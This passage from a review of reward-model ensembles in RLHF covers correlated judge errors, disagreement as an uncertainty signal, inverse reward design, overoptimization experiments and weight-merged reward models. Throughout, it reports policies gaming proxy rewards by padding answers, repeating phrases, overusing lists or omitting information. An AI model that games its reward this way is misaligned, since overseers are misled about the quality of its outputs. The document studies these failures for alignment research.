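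Wrong reference labels could explain part of the high correlation among frontier models, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong together when the label is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and judges are right 97 percent of the time with independent mistakes. Measured against those labels, each judge would appear about 92 percent accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and saw little change, but they did this for the ten open-weight judges, which make many more errors of their own. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, the three frontier models had an average accuracy of 71 percent and a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels could explain those figures only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

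Choosing ensemble members with different names or origins does not reliably make their errors less correlated. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models did with each other. Two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second copy to an ensemble raised its effective number by just 0.11. Errors were more correlated within model families than across them on one dataset, but less correlated on another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares 2,485 pairs of models, finds that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company, but only by about two percentage points. More accurate models also agree more on their errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models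 with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen.

Models can all make the same ordinary mistake, and a penalty for disagreement would not flag it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer on six of 198 science questions. Two of these cases did not hold up on inspection, and the other four came from a common convention or rule of thumb. On one chemistry question, for example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

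### Whether disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested this directly on reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and was trained on a random half of the data. They first trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the variance of the members' predictions and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth.

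The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36, which was reached with 42. Giving the members different data made no significant difference. The ensemble's probabilities were still well calibrated, in that predictions made with 80 percent confidence were correct about 80 percent of the time. Most of the uncertainty in these probabilities comes from noise in human choices, so they can be right on average even though disagreement is a weak indicator of which predictions are wrong.

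A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because even an ideal measure of uncertainty predicts only how large an error is likely to be. For example, if errors are normally distributed and the logarithms of their variances have a standard deviation of 1, even the exact variances have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the sizes of the actual errors. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough for good estimates. But part of the improvement with more members probably comes from measuring the variance more precisely. The relative standard error of the variance estimate falls from 100 percent with three members to 22 percent with 42, which leaves little room for further improvement from this source.

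In later comparisons, ensembles did modestly better than having no uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests on three preference datasets whether reward predictions are more accurate on the half of the examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Predictions were generally more accurate on the half selected by ensembles than on a random half, but this advantage was inconsistent across datasets and measures of accuracy.

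*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, one that randomly drops parts of a network and one that puts a Bayesian final layer on a single model. It counts a prediction as confident if the score intervals of the two answers don't overlap, and rates a method higher if more of its correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones are confident. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Ensembles of small scoring heads on a frozen network did much better if that network had already been trained as a reward model, but all the heads then inherit that training's errors. The comparison used ordinary benchmark answers, so it doesn't show how reliable the uncertainty estimates are on answers an optimizer has selected.

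Some measurements show only that the models in an ensemble differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, starting from the same Gemma model, and measured how much their scores for identical answers varied. Scores must vary for disagreement to be useful, but the variation could be unrelated to error.

*Wrong Together* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a different use of language models, simulating how people in several countries would answer questions. The models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, but disagreement between them still distinguished bad estimates from good ones. A randomly chosen bad estimate had more disagreement than a randomly chosen good one about 71 percent of the time for absolute estimates and 87 percent of the time for differences between estimates, compared with 50 percent for guessing.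 Disagreement probably worked better for differences because 65 percent of the shared error was the same in every country, and so cancels when countries are compared.

Choosing between answers to one prompt also depends only on the differences between their scores, so a shared error that affects all the answers equally would cancel. But the simulated answers had not been selected for high scores, as an optimizer's answers are, and that selection favors answers on which the shared error does not cancel.

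### Choosing what to ask people

If disagreement shows where a reward model is unreliable, asking people about those cases should improve it more than asking about random ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed and used disagreement among three reward models to choose which pairs to label. They compared this with random choice on simulated robots and Atari games, using artificial labels that always favored the clip with the higher true reward. By Gleave and Irving's count, choosing by disagreement made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks.

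Gleave and Irving found no such benefit for summaries. At each step they drew 16 human comparisons from an existing dataset and used the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, the one whose outcome the ensemble predicted with the least confidence, and one that a randomly chosen member scored highly. None of these methods was significantly better than random choice, either on Reddit posts or on news articles, which were out-of-distribution.

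Several differences could explain the conflict. The 2017 reward models did not start from a common pretrained model, their labels contained no human noise, and their pairs came from a policy that kept changing. The summary experiment was limited to existing comparisons, and on a fairly narrow task, random ones may be nearly as informative as selected ones. Gleave and Irving favor weak uncertainty estimates as the explanation, but they tested only one type of ensemble.

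Afrin and Shihab ran a small trial that used disagreement within an ensemble to choose prompts for training a language model. In three runs, the resulting model scored 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 higher on a separate reward model than one trained on random prompts. The 95 percent interval for the average gain is −0.023 to 0.069, too wide to show whether choosing prompts this way helps. The labels also came from the ensemble's mean score, so they would have repeated any error its members shared.

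Methods of this kind continue to appear. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, uses a single Bayesian reward model to find a strong answer and then a rival that would make an informative comparison. All of these methods have difficulty with shared errors. If every member of an ensemble predicts with 90 percent probability that people will prefer a padded answer to a concise one, their predictions have zero variance, and a rule that selects pairs by disagreement will never choose that one. Random selection will sometimes include such pairs, and people's answers can then correct the error.

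## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Disagreement among ensemble members is only a weak sign of error on ordinary answers, but a pessimistic rule could still help if the members disagree more about the answers an optimizer selects. Researchers test this by defining the true reward themselves and checking the optimizer's choices against it.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

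*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes such an experiment with a simulated robot on a grid of squares. In the scenario, an engineer, Alice, writes a proxy reward function for the robot. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice hadn't considered. Her proxy doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight across.

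Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence about what Alice wants. The method assumes that she chose it because it leads to good behavior in the training environment she had in mind. Let $\phi$ list the features of a path, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and let $w^{*\top}\phi$ be the path's true reward, where $w^*$ contains the true weight of each feature. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average of $\phi$ over the paths that the robot takes in training when it follows the proxy $\tilde w$, then the chance that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is

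$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

where $\beta$ is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

Here $Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever proxy she writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and $Z$. If the weights are independent under the prior, the robot therefore learns nothing about lava, though it does learn something about grass.

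Calculating $Z$ exactly would mean planning the robot's behavior for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other treats the robot's training behavior as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert, and infers the reward from those.

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain doesn't change the robot's behavior if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose a shortcut across two squares of lava takes 4 steps, a detour takes 8, and each step reduces the reward by 1. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, its average is 0, so the shortcut's expected reward is −4, compared with −8 for the detour. The robot in the experiment instead samples plausible reward functions and plans for the worst of them. In the worst case the shortcut's reward is −24 and the detour's is still −8, so the robot takes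 the detour.

The robot can take this minimum once for the whole path or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic because the minimum can come from a different reward function at each step. It also worked much better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the whole-path version did worse because it needs a single sampled function that captures the worst case for every terrain.

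As with an ensemble's minimum, the result depends on which outcome each reward function scores as zero. If every function gives one action a score of 0, the robot takes that action unless they all score the alternative higher. Of the three reference points compared, the best assigned zero reward to the average features from training, so the robot defaulted to behaving as it had in training.

The main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that had never mattered in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed on lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. This is the same kind of problem as Armstrong's smiling faces labeled "happy". In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy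 literally.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numerical readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. When Alice fitted her proxy directly to such readings from the familiar terrains, the results were similar to those of the simpler versions. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. Because a map has many squares, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target.

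A robot that avoided everything new would get a perfect score on this measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. The method also needs a prior that includes a good approximation to the true reward, which in these experiments was a weighted sum of features.

Scaling the method up has proved hard. In a comment on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), Rohin Shah wrote that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried and found it challenging to get working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named one obstacle, the need to solve planning problems explicitly during inference. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes little about the true reward except that one can compute an approximate posterior over it, but computing that posterior is demanding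 for a large neural network. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes much the same options for cautious planning, namely using the worst case for each state or path and comparing with a baseline.

Adam Gleave replied to Shah that the method would do well on Armstrong's problem because it has an explicit distribution over possible rewards. He added that Bayesian methods that learn from comparisons would have one too. An ensemble of reward models is a crude substitute for such a distribution but much easier to train.

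### The 2023 experiment with ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences by the developers of AlpacaFarm, a public test bed. A language model of 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Coste and colleagues then trained proxy reward models of three sizes, with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

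Each ensemble normally had five members of the same size, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons or more, the group also made a second dataset with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random.

The best-of-n experiments went up to $n = 12{,}500$, which took about 700 hours of GPU time for 1,000 prompts. With the 44-million-parameter models, all three aggregation rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

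The clean-label result says little about preventing overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found it difficult to produce any in best-of-n without adding noise. Percentage gains in a reward score also depend on where the scale puts zero. Win rates are easier to interpret. They give the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model scores an answer selected or trained with an ensemble above one from a single reward model, so 50 means no improvement. With noisy labels, the results for the smallest and largest reward models were:

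| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement comes from using several models, and pessimism adds only 1.5 to 3.6 points. For the 44-million-parameter models, the three rules are within half a point of one another, so overoptimization under the mean did little harm there. In reinforcement learning, taking the mean helps much less, and the variance penalty adds 7 to 8 points.

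In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the score it reached. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1.

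The experiment also recorded how much the members disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, and by about 20 percent when it trained with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. This supports the idea that an optimizer moves toward answers on which the members disagree, and that a variance penalty limits this. The variance doesn't show how much error the members shared.

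The results were not very sensitive to the settings. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little, and a wide range of values of $\lambda$ worked well. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35 percent label noise, and their gold scores stayed stable when the group extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The variance penalty and the minimum also outperformed single models when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

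A developer could not have gotten the same protection by keeping the single model with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. Among the five members trained on the same data, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

These models were small even in 2023 and are very small by current standards. Coste and colleagues call for tests with larger models and other datasets. They also trained all the reward models before optimization began, and leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting new comparisons.

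### Later tests and cheaper ensembles

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested the same three rules with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four reward models, the KL coefficient was 0.01, and the gold model had 13 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to test their own alternative, which gives one reward model eight copies of some of its layers, lets the copies specialize during training, and then averages their weights into a single ordinary network. In most configurations the merged model led to higher gold scores than any of the ensembles, but it didn't eliminate overoptimization either, since the gold score still declined after a peak.

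Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano compare answers from the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each ensemble's policy won and lost against two versions of the merged model; the rest were ties. The two versions differ in how many specialized copies were active at a time during training.

| Ensemble rule | Against the four-copy version | Against the six-copy version |
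|---|---|---|
| Mean | won 17.1, lost 11.8 | won 17.6, lost 22.0 |
| Variance penalty | won 9.6, lost 16.5 | won 13.7, lost 23.9 |
| Minimum | won 9.6, lost 27.0 | won 11.5, lost 28.3 |

The mean did best and the minimum worst against both opponents, whereas Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules beat the mean in reinforcement learning. The low KL coefficient doesn't explain the difference, because in the earlier experiment the mean needed a higher coefficient than the pessimistic rules did. Other differences might explain it, since Fu and Xue used comparisons made by people, had a language model judge the results, and never compared the ensembles directly with each other. Given the conflicting results of these two small experiments, it remains unclear whether pessimism improves on averaging in reinforcement learning.

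The comparison with a single reward model is also hard to interpret, because Fu and Xue's single TinyLlama reward model picked the preferred answer in 44.6 percent of test comparisons about helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles picked it in about 55 percent.

The four-member ensemble took about four times as long as a single model to train and to score each batch of answers. The merged model took twice as long as a single model to train but scored answers just as fast.

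Ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, called heads, take much less compute than ensembles of separate networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* describes ten heads on a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. Each head has 2,048 trainable parameters, so using ten instead of one adds almost no compute. But every head computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers from the shared network. If that network represents a true answer and a false one almost identically, each head will give the two answers nearly the same score, and disagreement among the heads won't reveal the mistake.

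Low-rank adapters are a compromise between separate heads on a shared network and fully separate models. They leave a network's large weight matrices fixed and add to each the product of two much thinner matrices. A rank-8 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 32,768 parameters, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix itself. Each ensemble member has its own adapters, so the members can represent the same answer differently. In their review of earlier work, Fu and Xue report that *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* found adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate heads.

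Some ensembles of this kind are optimistic. *PRISM* (2026), a method for improving chip designs, trains reward models with low-rank adapters and adds a multiple of the variance of their scores to the mean, which favors designs the models disagree about. This makes sense there because a synthesis tool evaluates the selected designs, so if the reward models have overrated one, the evaluation reveals the error and only one test is wasted.

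### What a gold reward can and cannot show

With a gold reward, experimenters can change one condition at a time, such as the share of wrong labels, and see how the peak in the true reward moves. Success in these experiments is harder to generalize to human preferences than failure is, because if a pessimistic rule fails to prevent overoptimization under controlled conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work with people.

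A gold model scores every answer in these experiments, so no preference is undefined. The experiments can therefore test whether pessimism protects against mistaken extrapolation, but not whether it deals sensibly with the undefined preferences that concern Steiner.

The label errors are also easier to handle than many human errors. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors had no consistent pattern for the ensemble members to learn. Human errors can have one, as the summarization labelers' apparently did. When a gold model supplies the labels, its biases count as the truth, so if it overrates long answers, a policy that pads its answers will appear to be improving.

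The gold model's scores for heavily optimized answers may also differ from people's judgments of them. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so it may share errors that come from those comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* distinguishes overoptimization from reward hacking, a broader term for gaining proxy reward in ways that the people in charge would not endorse. An experiment with a gold reward measures overoptimization but can miss other reward hacking.

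In sample answers from Coste and colleagues, pessimism removed an obvious symptom of overoptimization but did not make the answers accurate. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The minimum and the variance penalty, each used with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, produced four answers without this repetition. However, these answers put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three must be wrong.

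### Penalizing unfamiliar answers to checkable problems

Experiments on problems with known solutions don't need a gold model. Yu and colleagues used such problems to test caution, their method for making best-of-n pessimistic with only one reward model. They argue that ensembles are impractical because good reward models are expensive to train.

Caution penalizes an answer by how badly a second network, the predictor, reproduces the reward model's internal representation of it, since a large error suggests an unusual answer. In these experiments the representation comes from the reward model's first ten layers, and the predictor trains on the language model's own answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. No one has to label these answers as right or wrong. Writing $T(x,y)$ for the reward model's representation and $P(x,y)$ for the prediction, the pessimistic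 score is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The experiments put the reward and the penalty on a common scale and vary the penalty's weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best value of $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

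| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy when selecting by the reward model alone falls nearly 8 points from its peak, and adding the penalty prevents most of this loss. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2 percent over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5 percent over its final accuracy, both calculated from the combined method's peak. At $n = 512$, the combined method is ahead by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also describe its accuracy as rising steadily with $n$, but in their results it falls 1.5 points after the peak.

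The penalty has to be fairly strong. With a weight of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K at $n = 512$ was 72.5 percent, barely better than with no penalty, while a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0 percent. The choice of representation also matters. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model, the best result at $n = 512$ was 74.9 percent.

The larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representation with about half the error of the smaller ones, but led to slightly lower accuracy in selecting answers. Yu and colleagues explain that a very accurate predictor can also reproduce the representations of unusual answers, which then receive too small a penalty.

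Their examples suggest that much of the benefit on GSM8K comes from recognizing the required format, in which the final answer follows the marker "####". In one case, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, incorrect and lacked this marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't. A simple check for the marker might therefore achieve part of the same gain. The penalty would have little effect on a wrong answer that looks typical.

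The other two benchmarks test the method outside its training domain, since the predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. On both, adding the penalty to the reward model improved accuracy, but using the penalty alone improved it more. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model became so misleading that the combined method's accuracy still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

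Used alone, the penalty picks the answer that looks most like the model's usual answers to grade-school math problems, without estimating quality. Its success on BIG-Bench Hard shows that avoiding unusual answers can be safer than trusting a bad reward model, even when the measure of what is usual comes from a different kind of task. But the best weight on the penalty differed between GSM8K and the other two benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues could see this only because they had the correct answers.

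## Experiments with human preference data, and use by AI developers

In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained ensembles on comparisons made by people rather than by a gold model. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too alike if they all start from the same pretrained model.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

A reward model's training depends on two random seeds. The pretraining seed sets the network's initial weights and the text it learns from, and the fine-tuning seed affects how it learns from the comparisons. Most ensembles vary only the fine-tuning seed, because pretraining is far more expensive.

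The group pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The five members of a pretraining ensemble have different pretraining seeds, while the five members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

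The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, and those for the third learned from labeled examples of whether one text follows from another.

These tasks have no gold reward, so two models judged the optimized answers instead. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. It picked the preferred summary in 79.5 percent of held-out comparisons, against 71.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter models, but it could share their errors. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the comparisons. It judged each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the majority decided the result.

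### Where the reward models part

The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Among the 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A developer who tested the models this way would have had little reason to choose one over another.

Equally accurate models can still make different judgments. When two of these models each chose the better of two sampled summaries, they agreed 86 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 78 percent if they didn't. When they chose the best of 64, agreement fell to 43 and 26 percent. Some of that drop is expected, since more candidates give two models more chances to disagree about the best one.

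The scores that the models gave each other's choices are more informative. On average, a model scored an ordinary summary at 0.67 and its own choice from 64 candidates at 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining scored those choices at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. So 89 percent of the apparent gain remained when the scores came from models with the same pretraining, and 76 percent when they came from models with different pretraining. The higher figure is probably less trustworthy, because models with the same pretraining are more likely to share the errors of the model that made the choice. The gap remained with larger models.

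Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the group sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less correlated during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. As in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, optimization had shifted the answers toward those on which the reward models disagree.

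### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation as ways to combine the scores of an ensemble's reward models. The table gives results for best-of-n with reward models of 3 billion parameters, using 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for conversations. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 judge scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy. A single reward model reached 85.3 percent on summaries and 77.9 percent on conversations.

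| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Conversations, fine-tuning ensemble | Conversations, pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The mean did best in every column, so pessimism brought no benefit here. On summaries, using models with different pretraining raised the mean's score by 2.7 points, more than the difference between any two rules in a column. The pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean only with small reward models for summaries. With 220-million-parameter models, for example, a pretraining ensemble reached 73.1 percent with the standard-deviation penalty and 72.1 percent with the mean.

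Reinforcement learning puts more optimization pressure on a reward model. The next table shows the T5 judge's average score for conversations when the reward models had 220 million parameters. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
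|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Every score in the four columns falls when the coefficient drops from 0.05 to 0.025, which shows overoptimization. The scores fall least for the pretraining ensembles, and the plain mean again does better than the pessimistic rule. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. With a pretraining ensemble, the judge's score fell only when the members had 220 million parameters.

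Varying the pretraining of an ensemble's members didn't always help much more than varying only their fine-tuning. On summaries, with the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, averaging over a fine-tuning ensemble gave a score of 2.36 and averaging over a pretraining ensemble gave 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model. On the task of staying true to a news article, both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains.

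PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models. In best-of-n, its ratings showed a significant advantage for pretraining ensembles on summaries, but no significant difference between the types of ensemble on conversations. In reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's did, probably because the T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and so shares some of their errors.

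### Errors that every member rewards

The group then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in reinforcement learning. The clearest example was the use of lists in conversations. About 8 percent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against individual members had the same effect for three of the five. The ensemble therefore did not prevent this habit, even though its members had been pretrained separately.

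The increase in lists from 8 to 50 percent takes the policy far from the comparison data, and that data gives no obvious reason to favor lists. Lists are not bad in themselves, though, and the experiment didn't measure whether people thought these answers were worse.

Optimization had similar effects on the other tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization turned these slight preferences into large changes. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with less information has less room for errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded that strategy, which may be why ensembles helped so little on this task.

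Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation. Ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between members change how an answer is classified. Far from their training data they can be overconfident, and an optimizer may move answers from the boundary into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. No aggregation rule would fix this, because the members' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share.

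### How the 2023 results have held up

These experiments used reward models that are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But Afrin and Shihab and Hossain and colleagues later measured correlated errors, which supports the finding about shared errors and suggests that separate pretraining doesn't make errors independent, even when different developers do it.

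The evidence on pessimism is less settled. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules had an advantage in reinforcement learning, but Eisenstein and colleagues, and later Fu and Xue, found that the mean performed best or nearly best. Both experiments in which the mean did well used human comparisons, and a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct human errors that every model in the ensemble learns. That could explain the conflict, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

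### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

To avoid scoring every answer with several models, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed merging the members of an ensemble into one model before using them. If $\phi_i$ is the list of all the parameters (or weights) of member $i$, the merged model has the parameters

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where $M$ is the number of members. The developer still has to fine-tune every member, but the merged model needs no more memory or computing time than a single one when it scores answers.

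Averaging two networks' parameters would normally produce a network that doesn't work. For example, two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the average would mix unrelated units. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have parameters close enough to avoid this. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that merging two such reward models produces one at least as accurate as the two are on average.

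A short calculation shows why the merged model behaves like an ensemble's mean. If the members' parameters are close together, member $i$'s score for an answer is approximately

$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + (\phi_i - \bar\phi)\cdot\nabla r_{\bar\phi}$$

where $\nabla r_{\bar\phi}$ records how the score changes with each parameter. The deviations $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ sum to zero, so averaging over the members leaves $r_{\bar\phi}$, the merged model's score. The members' disagreement about the answer comes from those same deviations. Once the developer keeps only $\bar\phi$, there is one score per answer and no spread to penalize.

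The merged model only approximately matches an ensemble's mean, and the differences can be useful. In a simplified setting, each training run learns feature $j$ of the answers with probability $p_j$. A large ensemble's mean then weights the feature in proportion to $p_j$, but the merged model weights it in proportion to $p_j^2$. The square arises because a feature contributes only through a unit that detects it and an output weight that uses it, and merging averages these separately.

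A quirk that one run in five learns therefore has a relative weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model. The lower weight would help with random label errors if each run memorizes them differently. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, a merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

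But a feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full weight. If all the members reward length, so will the merged model, and length will have 25 times the weight of the one-in-five quirk, up from 5 times. Ramé and colleagues give length as an example of a bias that merging is likely to preserve.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large PaLM language model instead of people. They also used that model to judge the results, so this is closer to a gold-reward experiment than to one with human preferences. In 79.4 percent of comparisons, a policy trained with reinforcement learning for 3,500 steps against six merged reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. Merging ten models delayed overoptimization further but didn't raise the peak score on a separate, larger reward model, and that score still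 fell in the end.

The evidence that merging beats ordinary ensembles is weaker. The merged models did better, but the group tested only ensembles of two, to save computation. They also left out ensembles whose members had different pretraining, the kind that had helped most in 2023. The method can't merge such members because it requires a common starting point. A developer who merges reward models therefore loses that source of variety as well as the disagreement between members.

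*Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how training on preferences can amplify a bias, tested a merged reward model against a shared bias of this kind, along with two other types of reward model designed to resist reward hacking. All three scored biased answers above unbiased ones. In reinforcement learning, the share of biased answers rose with all three, but much faster with the merged model. In best-of-n, the bias and the win rate both grew as the number of candidates increased. Merging may therefore protect against errors specific to individual training runs, but not against errors that all the runs learn.

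### Using disagreement to find training examples

Developers can seek out answers on which reward models disagree, instead of keeping the optimizer away from them. They can then identify the answers that a reward model overrates and add them to its training data. If this works, the reward model's domain of validity grows to include those answers.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to produce such answers. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: $R_1$, which they want to improve, and $R_2$, which serves as a check. The language model learns to maximize

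$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{while keeping}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers to the prompt. They tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

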